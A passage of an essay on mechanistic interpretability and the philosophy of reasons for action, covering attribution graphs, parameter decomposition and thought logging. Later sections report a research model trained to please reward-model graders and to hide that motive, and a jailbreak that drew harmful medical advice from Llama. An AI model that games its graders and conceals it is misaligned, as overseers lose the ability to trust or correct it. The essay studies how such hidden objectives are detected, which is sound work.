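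*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found very similar steps outside Anthropic's models, in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method.

### A rhyme and a sum

An intermediate result can also concern words that the model has yet to write. Haiku rhymed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to pick the rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features then activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break,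 Haiku ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

The researchers also activated "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features. When Haiku does plan, an explanation of why it wrote "like" has to cite a word that comes later in the poem, and a ranking of the words in the prompt could not include that word.

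In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, two paths combined to give 95. One worked out the last digit, 5, from a 6 and a 9, and the other estimated the sum at around 92. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. They warn against reading too much into this, since suppressing the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

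The path for the last digit contains a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. A feature's total input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so if h(x, y) is its input for x and y, then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

To detect a sum of 5, a feature would have to be above its threshold for both pairs on the left. It would then also be above its threshold for at least one pair on the right, even though those pairs sum to 4 and 6. So no single feature can detect the sum directly from the digits.

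The same argument applies to the invoice. A feature that detected a difference between two digits would have to be active for (1, 2) and for (2, 1). But

h(1, 2) + h(2, 1) = h(1, 1) + h(2, 2)

so it would also be active for at least one pair of matching digits. The assistant's model must compare the account numbers in some other way, either through intermediate features or through attention, which multiplies a query by a key and so can test directly for a match.

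Some steps recur on very different prompts. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so experiments like this are needed to show that a step found there belongs to a more general procedure.

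### Where the method fails

These cases are among the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues had not extended it to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens. The method also struggles when the model takes many internal steps, and when no single output token is decisive, because each graph explains only one. The invoice would be hard for all three reasons. The instructions, the invoice and the supplier's record would probably run to thousands of tokens, and it is not obvious which word of the reply commits the assistant to asking.

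Tracing can fail in another way when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt that scrambled the letters of the key words, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

When the method does work, many of the features in a graph are necessary but uninformative. In the addition example, many of them represented only that the prompt was about numbers, or made the model more likely to output a number. Without them Haiku might not have given a number at all, but they do not explain why it gave 95 rather than 94. Lindsey and colleagues call such parts "boring" and leave them out of their simplified diagrams. Craver and Kaplan's standard permits this when the question is why the model gave one number rather than another. However, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately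 do not measure how much of the output a simplified diagram accounts for, so readers have to trust the researchers' judgement about what to leave out.

A graph also contains only active features, although inactive ones can matter just as much. Haiku has features that are active by default and lead it to reply that it cannot answer, but features for famous people suppress them. The suppressed features are therefore absent from a graph for a question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This comparison applies Lipton's method of contrastive explanation to a network. A researcher who wanted to know why the assistant did not pay would similarly need a second invoice with the right account number, since the features that normally lead to payment may have been inactive on the first.

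### What attention was looking for

The most serious gap follows from fixing the attention patterns. The graph includes the information that attention moved but not why it was moved. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and ends, a sentence later, with the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The graph leaves out how an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it, which research on much simpler models had already explained.

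In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the tokens that mark option B, but it did not explain how the model identified 1945, the date listed there, as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these features were important. The researchers could only guess how attention used them. Their intervention experiments normally hold attention fixed, as the graphs do, so the experiments cannot reveal what the graphs miss here.

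In the invoice example, if an attention head compares the account numbers by matching a query against a key, the graph might trace the assistant's question back to both numbers without including the comparison. It would then be little more than a good ranking of input features.

As a remedy, Ameisen and colleagues suggest breaking down the match between a query and a key by feature. If the current position has feature activations fᵢ and the earlier position has activations gⱼ, the score for the match is, apart from error terms, a sum over pairs of features:

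attention score = sum over all i and j of fᵢ × gⱼ × mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ depends on the head's parameters. A large term for the pair "looking for what follows Aunt" and "preceded by Aunt" would explain why the head attended to "Sally". The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 235 active features at each position, there are over 55,000 for every head and every pair of positions. The work may also be spread over several heads, in which case studying one head at a time could mislead. A later paper that *CLT-Forge* (2026) cites, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extends attribution graphs by way of such pairs.

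### Why the graph is not the computation

Even a graph that included every arrow would describe the model's behaviour only near one input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which approximates a curve near one point, for example with a straight line.

Suppose a feature has an activation of a = 1, and its effect on the next step is either a² or 2a − 1. At a = 1, both expressions equal 1 and have a slope of 2. An arrow calculated as activation times slope has a strength of 2 in either case, so the graphs look identical. But if a rises to 2, the first expression gives 4 and the second gives 3. If the feature is switched off (a = 0), the first falls by 1 and the second by 2. The arrow predicts the effect correctly only when the relation is a straight line, so we need the function itself to know what the model would do in other circumstances.

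The graph can also contain steps that differ from the model's own. In a test of analogies between cities and countries, Ameisen and colleagues built one graph with a separate transcoder for each layer and another with a cross-layer transcoder. The first graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The second merged these into features in the first layer and was much easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But the first graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the second did not. If these features reinforce each other in the original model too, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

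Training encourages such shortening. Like the training of a sparse autoencoder, it penalises active features, and here the penalty for each has the form

λ × tanh(c × size of the feature's contributions × activation)

where λ and c are constants. Since tanh never exceeds 1, no feature costs more than λ at any token. Seven active features in a chain can cost nearly 7λ, while one early feature that writes to all seven layers costs at most λ. If both reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers equally well, training prefers the single feature, whether or not the model works that way.

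Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in its corrected replacement, then compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The differences grew considerably over further layers. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows, unless experiments on the original model confirm the chain.

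### Taking the parameters apart

A different approach divides up the model's own parameters instead of imitating the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that methods such as transcoders replace the network's calculations with ones of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the parameters or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar data. They hold that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computational graph, the network of calculations the model itself performs.

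Their method writes each matrix of parameters as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents. Subcomponent c has a direction v꜀ that it reads and a direction u꜀ that it writes, so for an input x the matrix W gives

Wx = u₁(v₁ · x) + u₂(v₂ · x) + … + a remainder

If x has no part along v₁, the first subcomponent does nothing on that input, and deleting it doesn't change the output. The subcomponents are trained so that they and the remainder add up to the original parameters, and so that each input requires as few subcomponents as possible. Any subcomponents that an input does not require should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination.

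The words "in any combination" make this a demanding condition. Suppose two subcomponents contribute +5 and −5 to some internal value. Removing only one shifts the value by 5, but removing both changes nothing, which could make it seem that the model does not use them here. An earlier method of the same family tested random partial removals, which in this example would shift the value by about 1.7 on average. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the removals that do the most damage. They call this adversarial ablation and train the subcomponents to withstand it.

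Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They report that the decomposed model behaves much like the original, and that the adversarial training makes the decomposition more faithful to the model's mechanisms than its predecessor was. They also report a better balance between using few parts and reproducing the model's output than transcoders achieve. Surviving the search is good evidence that the decomposition is faithful, but not proof, because nobody can check every combination of partial removals, and a stronger search might find a more damaging one.

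The method also works on attention, where transcoders do not. The attention subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found typically span several heads. For example, a query-side subcomponent that responds to some forms of the verb "to be" interacts with a key-side subcomponent to detect the word "it" followed by such a verb. A graph with fixed attention omits this kind of fact, though the example comes from a much smaller model than Haiku.

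To test their understanding further, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model's parameters by hand, and its predictions of emotions changed in a predictable way. To study particular behaviours, such as choosing between "his" and "her" or closing a bracket, they still draw attribution graphs, now with subcomponents as the nodes. They calculate the arrows from gradients, so each arrow again records a slope at one point, which isn't enough to distinguish a² from 2a − 1. They have studied non-linear interactions between subcomponents only in a preliminary way, and they acknowledge that understanding how networks use their parameters will take much more work.

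### Can the reading be automated?

Even a trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, though the key mechanisms are often visible within ten minutes, according to Lindsey and colleagues. The experiments needed to confirm that picture take more time. Researchers can also misread features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought, based on example texts alone, that the feature for 6 plus 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They discovered the error only because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, and no such complete test exists for a feature such as "caution".

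*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features to reduce the work of labelling them. Arora and colleagues go further and automate the sequence from tracing to written descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of a transcoder's features. For each neuron, they calculate how much every input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely outputs. An algorithm groups neurons with similar contribution profiles, although a person still chooses the number of groups. One language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's profile from each description alone.

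This requires a label to describe what a group does as well as what activates it. It also takes more of the text into account. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, which casts doubt on labels based on short snippets.

On questions about state capitals, they compared the automatic descriptions with human ones. A score of 1 means that the predictions track the real profile perfectly:

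| What the description has to predict | Human descriptions | Automatic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens contributed | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which outputs the group promoted | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring candidate for each group. Some were still poor. The automatic description of the inputs to the "say Austin" group scored 0.44, while the human one scored 0.67. People had also already worked out this task, so they knew what a good result would look like.

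Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a less familiar case, in which Llama gave harmful medical advice in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. They found groups of neurons responsible for the advice, and changing the activity of these groups affected the behaviour. However, they block the routes through queries and keys when they calculate their arrows, so if the jailbreak worked by redirecting the model's attention, their descriptions would not include that step.

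## When is an internal step a reason for what the model does?

Tracing a network's steps reveals causes, but not every cause of an action is a reason for it. The assistant may have acted for a reason if it asks about the invoice because the account numbers differ, but not if it asks because a software fault turns every tenth payment into a question. Philosophers of action have long tried to explain this difference in people, and many of the same difficulties arise with language models.

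### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative from motivating reasons. A normative reason favours or justifies an action, as judged by a well-informed and impartial observer. A motivating reason is one that a person takes to favour her action and that guides her in acting. The two coincide in an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez (2008), where a person's need for iron is a reason for her to eat more spinach and is also the reason she does so.

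A good reason for an action can also differ from the consideration that explains it. Suppose a fraudster has broken into the supplier's email account. That is an excellent reason to check the invoice, but if no information about the break-in reached the model, it did not influence the assistant. Or suppose the clerk mistyped the number on file and the supplier's account never changed. The assistant may still have asked because it treated the number as changed, in which case a false consideration explains the question.

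Other causes explain an action without being considerations. Othello kills Desdemona because he is jealous, but he acts on the false consideration that she has been unfaithful, not on the consideration that he is jealous. Similarly, an internal feature labelled "caution" might help explain why the assistant asked its question without being something the assistant took to count in favour of asking. If a question and a payment were almost equally probable continuations, the software's random choice of a token would also partly explain why the assistant asked, but a random number does not count in favour of asking.

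### Having a reason and acting for it

Suppose a clerk holds back a payment to a supplier. She knows that the supplier's account number has changed, which would justify holding back the payment, but she also dislikes the supplier and may have acted from dislike alone. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason and do what it favours, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". He took a reason to consist of a favourable attitude, such as wanting to avoid fraud, and a belief, such as thinking that holding back the payment would help. In his view, the clerk acts for this reason only if the attitude and the belief cause her to act.

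According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not be causes. One of their arguments was that we learn about causes through induction and laws, but people usually know why they acted without using either. Davidson replied that we often know causes without knowing the laws. Someone who sees a stone hit a window knows why the glass broke, even if she can't state a law that predicts which blows break which windows. On this point, Davidson requires less of an explanation than Hempel and Oppenheim do.

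A language model could likewise compute that the numbers differ and ask for confirmation without the first causing the second. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies Davidson's distinction to models that deceive. It argues that researchers need causal evidence that an objective organises a model's behaviour before they attribute that objective to the model, even if the objective would make sense of the behaviour.

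Davidson also held that the strongest cause need not be the best reason. People sometimes act against their better judgement, as when someone who thinks she should go home stays for another drink. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, recalls defending the causal view against this difficulty by separating a reason's causal strength from how good the person considers it. The influence scores in an attribution graph measure only causal strength. The changed number could be the better reason for the assistant's question even if the size of the sum contributed more to it.

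### The climber

Even when the right belief and desire cause a behaviour, they may not be the reason for it, as Davidson showed with an example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and realises he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused what they would have justified, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

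The philosopher Bill Brewer sees a fault in how the thought led to the fall. It gave the climber a reason to let go, but the fact that it was a reason had no bearing on what happened. An equally frightening thought might have loosened his grip just as well, even if it was a reason to hold on tighter, such as the thought that his partner was about to die.

Christopher Peacocke suggested in *Holistic Explanation* (1979) that in intentional action, what a person does must vary systematically with the content of the intention. Others have proposed different conditions, while *On deviant causal chains* argues that no general criterion is needed. In 1963 Davidson hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he later concluded that he could not do so without using the notion of intention.

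The assistant could also have a deviant causal chain. Suppose its model detects that the numbers differ, and this disrupts a later step that writes payment commands. The company's software then falls back on a standard message, "Please confirm the account details." Detecting the difference caused the message and would also have justified it, but a misspelt street name that disrupted the same step would have produced the same message.

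One can test for this by swapping the content, as in the swap from "Texas" to "California", and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. If the same activity could be made to stand for a changed company name, the assistant should ask about the name. Passing this test is better evidence against a deviant chain than the effect of switching the activity off. But a pocket calculator would also pass, so the test cannot show that a system is the kind of thing that acts for reasons.

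### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), which Davidson was partly answering, Elizabeth Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional if "Why are you doing that?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason. Someone can reject the question by saying "I wasn't aware that I was doing it." Other answers give a cause but no reason, as when a person who knocked a cup off a table explains that she saw a face at the window and it made her jump.

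In Anscombe's main example, a man moves the handle of a pump up and down. Asked why, he could answer that he is pumping water, filling the tank of a house, and poisoning the people who live there with water that someone has contaminated. These answers describe one action in terms of wider and wider purposes. Anscombe thinks we understand his reasons when we see how each purpose serves the next, and that we need not look for an earlier mental event that set his arm moving. She also holds that he knows what he is doing without observing himself. Whether a model has anything similar depends partly on how far we can trust its reports about itself.

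Philosophers still dispute whether explanations by reasons are causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that they are as dominant, though some philosophers believe that acting with an intention involves a purpose that causal guidance by reasons cannot capture. Alvarez sides with Anscombe in *Kinds of Reasons* (2010). Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, offers another alternative to Davidson, centred on the person's own reasons. Roughly, someone takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out that intention.

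Anscombe's account suggests describing the assistant as writing a question to get the employee to confirm the number, in order to avoid paying a fraudster. An attribution graph for a single token may not show this order of purposes, because the purpose extends over the whole reply and whatever the assistant does next.

Davidson would ask what makes it true that the assistant queried the payment to avoid fraud, rather than to comply with a rule about large sums. Someone who follows Anscombe can point to the rest of the behaviour. If the assistant is avoiding fraud, it should hold the payment until it receives an answer, and it should not accept confirmation from the suspicious sender. Researchers could test both predictions by changing the circumstances, so the two theories would often lead them to run the same experiments. The theories may disagree about an assistant whose behaviour fits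 the purpose when nothing inside it corresponds to that purpose. On Davidson's causal view, something in the model has to correspond to the purpose and produce the behaviour.

### Triggers and training

Suppose a terrorist plants a bomb in a general's car, and it explodes when the general turns the ignition key. Fred Dretske, who developed his account most fully in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), calls the turning of the key the triggering cause, which explains why the bomb went off when it did. The terrorist's work is the structuring cause, which explains why turning the key set off a bomb when it would normally just have started the engine.

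Dretske used this distinction to explain how the content of an internal state can affect behaviour. If learning connected a state to a behaviour because the state indicates some condition, then what the state indicates helps to explain why it now causes that behaviour. A thermostat contains a metal strip whose bending indicates the temperature and switches on the heating. But an engineer connected the strip to the heating because its bending indicates the temperature, so Dretske attributes the reason to the engineer and not to the thermostat.

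A model's training is a structuring cause on a very large scale. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the model's errors or increase its reward. Suppose the assistant's model developed a feature that was active when two account numbers differed. Suppose also that training strengthened the link from this feature to asking a question, because asking in those cases received a higher reward. Then C is the feature, F is the difference between the numbers and M is the question. The changed number triggered Tuesday's question, and the training explains why a changed number leads the model to ask.

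A model's training history explains why it has one mechanism and not another. The history cannot improve on the weights for predicting what the model will do, because the weights and the input already determine its output probabilities. Suppose a feature that responds to changed numbers also responds to unfamiliar layouts. Experiments on the finished model would reveal this, but only the history could show whether training rewarded the model for asking about layouts or whether changed numbers and unfamiliar layouts occurred together in the examples. An engineer needs to know which it was before training the next version.

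Dretske's stronger claim, that an agent's reasons depend on its history of learning, is harder to accept. If an exact copy of the trained model were assembled by chance, it would give the same answers by the same internal steps. On Dretske's account, it would still have no reasons, because learning did not connect its features to its outputs. But a model's history can explain where its mechanism came from without being a condition for having reasons.

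Developers also choose the training examples and rewards, so the reasons arguably belong to them, as the thermostat's belong to its engineer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* raises a similar difficulty. A model's training and input cause its response, and random sampling affects which response occurs but does not supply an objective. If a model deceives someone because researchers instructed it to pursue an objective, the instruction may fully explain that objective. None of the experimental designs tested in the paper could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own.

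People get aims from their parents and employers, so the fact that an objective came from outside a model doesn't settle whether it is a reason for what the model does. It is easier to test whether the objective still guides the model when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### A model trained to please its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues created a model with such an objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a separate network that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks's team gave their model training texts about a fictional study that found certain biases in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it directly to satisfy some of these biases but not others. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motivation when asked.

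The model also began to satisfy the other biases. One was a supposed preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Nobody had trained the model to write such verses, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a one-line poem, it added a verse of this kind about 85% of the time.

They trained a transcoder for this model and found a feature that represented the biases described in the fictional study. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, laid out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. Without the dialogue format, it was active for only one of the same texts, a request for a poem. Of five related features, two were also active in all 100 dialogues, and the others in 92, 68 and 19.

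The attribution graphs suggested that the dialogue format activated the bias features, which then combined with features for the subject at hand. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the bias features:

| Behaviour | Normally | With bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|
| Begins a verse about the poem it has just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentions calling the emergency services after listing law schools | 42% | 6% |
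| Encourages the user to vote after listing law schools | 56% | 0% |

The figures for law schools come from only 50 sampled replies, but the effects are large. The bias features helped produce the behaviour, as Davidson's account requires of a reason. The model also satisfied new biases it learned about only from the prompt. A fixed habit of adding verses would not produce that, so the model's representation of reward models' preferences seems to have shaped its behaviour.

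The model added a verse in one dialogue and mentioned voting in another because the requests differed. The main bias feature is active in every dialogue, so its presence cannot explain that difference. It does help explain why a request for a poem leads to an extra verse in this model when it would not in most others. Explaining why the feature is active whatever the topic requires looking at training. Lindsey and colleagues propose that training made the biases part of the character the model adopts as an assistant. A list of active features would include the bias feature in each case, but would not separate these questions.

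The chocolate bias, which Marks's team had trained directly, had a second cause. Asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed weakly to this answer, while stronger routes ran directly to it from features for things like herbs, which normally have nothing to do with chocolate. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features, the model answered "vegetables", so the weak route still made a difference. The explanation "It said chocolate because reward models like chocolate" is therefore true but incomplete, because it omits a trained habit that contributed more.

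These experiments do not show whether the model had a goal of pleasing reward models. It might instead have represented how an assistant of its kind behaves and acted accordingly. Choosing between these descriptions requires deciding what it takes for a model to have a goal.

### Whether models have reasons at all

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a deliberately undemanding answer. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes Dennett's three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and the object's physical makeup, and the design stance relies on what its parts are for. The intentional stance involves treating the object as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

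One can predict a chess computer's next move by listing the legal moves, ranking them by how well they would serve someone who wants to win, and expecting one of the best. This is much easier than calculating what the electronics will do. Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and that it is a mistake to ask whether its beliefs are literal or metaphorical.

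According to the intentional stance, the assistant wants to avoid paying a fraudster if attributing that desire to it helps us predict what it does. The attribution would still be wrong if the assistant ignored changed numbers on small invoices. But this stance could not distinguish two assistants that behaved alike in all circumstances for different internal reasons.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that the success of the intentional stance does not establish agency. He argues that reasons do not guide a model's outputs, that the outputs are not commitments the model has made, that its words get their meaning from people, and that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how it works. Keshet is right that a random choice of token is not a decision. But if a complete physical description of a person's brain would also leave out her reasons,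 his point about probabilistic mappings would imply that she has none either. Davidson held that the same event can have both a physical description and one in terms of reasons, and this could also be true of a calculation in a network. Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, which may well require more than having reasons.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current language models may already respond to reasons to some extent, using a weak standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets this standard if, in at least some alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on that reason. An assistant that pays only when the numbers match does act differently when they don't, but its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it recognises a reason to do so.

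Some philosophers approach the question through meaning. On one theory, a model's words are about the world if the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and things outside it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even if this theory is correct, it doesn't show that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality and agency that people attribute to them.

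### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers wants to explain AI systems by their attitudes without first settling whether they have minds. He therefore uses looser counterparts of belief and desire, which even a thermostat has, and calls them "generalised propositional attitudes". An example from Anscombe's book helps to distinguish attitudes like belief from attitudes like desire. If a shopper's purchases do not match his shopping list, he has bought the wrong things. If a detective following him records the purchases and his list does not match them, the detective has to correct the list. Likewise, a thermostat revises its belief-like reading to fit the room, but heats the room to fit its desire-like setting.

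Chalmers argues that generalised attitudes do not require consciousness, understanding or a mind. This answers the objection that AI systems cannot have beliefs because they lack these things. But if a thermostat has generalised attitudes, then finding them in a language model does not show that the model can deliberate or deserve blame. They are still enough to distinguish what a system represents as a fact from what it has as a goal.

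Another objection is that beliefs and desires are the wrong framework. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland regard them as crude categories of everyday psychology, and they may fit AI systems even less well than they fit people. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need better categories, but he expects these to include something close to goals and models of the world, because without them it is hard to explain what people or AI systems do. He also thinks beliefs and desires must at least roughly guide action. If a system wants X and believes an act will bring X about, it will tend to perform that act.

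Judging by the hidden-goal model, this framework fits some behaviour better than others. The model's response to newly described biases is easy to explain by what it represented about reward models. The direct route from herbs to chocolate is better described as a habit, and saying that the model believed chocolate improves soup would be misleading. Williams and colleagues report a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who set out four criteria for belief that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

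Chalmers also argues that an account of a system's algorithm does not make attitudes unnecessary. He regards the two kinds of explanation as complementary. He grants that the algorithmic account could predict everything the system does, often better than an explanation by attitudes. But he argues that people may be unable to understand it, that it would not tell us why the system acted, and that it may miss generalisations.

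The reply about "why" is the weakest of these. It assumes what it needs to prove, because someone who thinks the algorithm explains everything will say that the algorithm already explains why the system acted. The point about understanding is correct for a printout of every calculation, but an algorithm can also have a short description, such as "check whether the number differs from the record".

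The point about generalisations is stronger. Suppose the assistant uses different internal steps to check account numbers, telephone numbers and postal addresses, and asks about any that have changed. Saying that it wants to avoid paying an impostor covers all three cases and lets us predict that it will also query a changed email address. A more abstract description of the algorithm might capture the same pattern without mentioning a want. But if that description includes a state that selects whichever action is expected to prevent fraud, it already includes something very like a goal, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call it.

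### Judging a decision without its mechanism

People usually judge one another's decisions without knowing what happened in anyone's brain. Zerilli argues that this is often enough for automated decisions too. If a town council bans tall buildings, nobody asks for scans of the members' brains. People want to know that the council believed the ban would protect recreational facilities and wanted to protect them. An explanation of a machine's decision, Zerilli argues, is often sufficient for judging whether the decision was justified if it meets two conditions:

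- It has the structure of an explanation by beliefs and desires, or something close to it, which keeps it short and meaningful.
- It tracks the system's behaviour, so that one can use it to predict outputs much better than by chance.

Zerilli supports this with an argument from parity. Human officials give reasons of this kind when they explain their decisions, and the systems he has in mind replace those officials. He doubts that machines' explanations will be less faithful than people's. An explanation that meets both conditions allows someone who knows the relevant standards, such as those of fair sentencing, to judge the decision, which may still be wrong.

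The classifier that mistook huskies in snow for wolves illustrates his argument. The explanation "It took snow to indicate a wolf, and there was snow in this picture" is short and predicts what the classifier will do. It also shows that the decision was unjustified, because snow is not a property of wolves. Similarly, if a tool rated a prisoner as dangerous because of her Hispanic heritage and her brother's conviction for union picketing, she would have grounds for a legal challenge without knowing how its network was wired.

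Critics such as Rudin object that an explanation of this kind may misdescribe the mechanism. Zerilli discusses a tool that predicts reoffending from a person's age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the tool's scores accurately even though race is not one of its inputs. Zerilli concedes that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading, but still considers it valuable because it reflects a real correlation that is partly due to discrimination.

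But the explanation could also mislead someone who wanted to act on it. An official who ordered race removed from the tool's inputs would achieve nothing, because race, like the barometer, would predict the outcome here without causing it. We can avoid this problem if tracking behaviour includes predicting the results of interventions. The explanation would then fail, because changing only the person's race would leave the score unchanged. Zerilli describes methods that vary one feature at a time, so his account can accommodate this stricter condition.

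Goals are harder to check. Zerilli describes prediction as working out a policy, which is what a system does in each situation, from its objective and environment. Explanation runs in the opposite direction:

prediction: f(objective, environment) = policy

explanation: f⁻¹(policy) = objective, environment

The second calculation rarely has a unique answer. An assistant that aims to prevent fraud and one that aims to impress an auditor may follow the same policy while the auditor is watching. Telling them apart requires situations in which their policies differ, or evidence from inside the models.

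Zerilli accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation. Engineers need one to repair a malfunction, and it may also be necessary when a system relies on a correlation that nobody understands. One system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated asthma patients more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system counted asthma as a good sign could not have judged whether to follow its recommendations.

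He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, so one can take their goals at face value. That is reasonable for the kind of system he has in mind, such as a classifier trained to sort loan applications, but it does not hold for the language model that Marks's team trained to please reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Someone who tested that model on arithmetic and geography might have attributed all its answers to a wish to be helpful, and would have discovered the mistake only by asking for a poem or examining the model's internals.

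## Can a model's reasons be read from its internal states?

Lindsey and colleagues knew about the grader-pleasing model's hidden objective before they looked for it, because Marks's team had put it there. With most models, nobody knows in advance which reasons to look for. A more general method would have to list a model's attitudes as they arise and show which ones led to others.

### Thought logging

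Chalmers calls this thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a model's computation, and about its surroundings where these matter, and output a running list of the model's judgements, goals and other attitudes. In his example of a log for a chess program, the program has the goal of winning and assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8. It then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

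No log could list every attitude a model has. Anyone who believes that the account number has changed arguably also believes that it has changed or the moon is made of cheese, along with infinitely many similar propositions. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most significant ones. However, a log of active attitudes could omit an aim that influences every payment. The aim of not paying fraudsters, for example, might be built into the model's parameters without ever appearing as a separate pattern of activity.

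Chalmers also describes two extensions. Reason logging adds a link from an earlier attitude to a later one wherever the earlier played a substantial part in forming the later. Mechanism logging adds the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. An invented reason log for the invoice might look like this:

| Entry | Attitude | Content | Supported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgement | The account number differs from the one on file | – |
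| 2 | Judgement | The sum is large | – |
| 3 | Judgement (probability 0.2) | The invoice is forged | 1 |
| 4 | Goal | Not to pay a forged invoice | – |
| 5 | Goal | To ask the employee to confirm the number | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Action | Asks the employee | 5 |

The last column implies that the assistant would not have asked if the two numbers had matched, however large the sum. Without that column, the log would also fit an assistant that asks because the sum is large. A mechanism log might add which attention heads compared the two numbers.

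If entries 1 and 2 both supported entry 3, the links in the log would not show whether either entry was enough alone or both were needed. Feature scores have the same ambiguity. The frightened climber's belief and desire played a substantial part in loosening his grip, but they were not his reasons for letting go. A link in a reason log should therefore mean that the later attitude depended on the content of the earlier one.

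Chalmers acknowledged in 2025 that no broad and reliable technique for thought logging existed, and he expected the work to take decades. AI researchers have far better access to a network than anyone has to another person's brain, but they still need a way to translate the network's numerical states into propositions.

### Information and use

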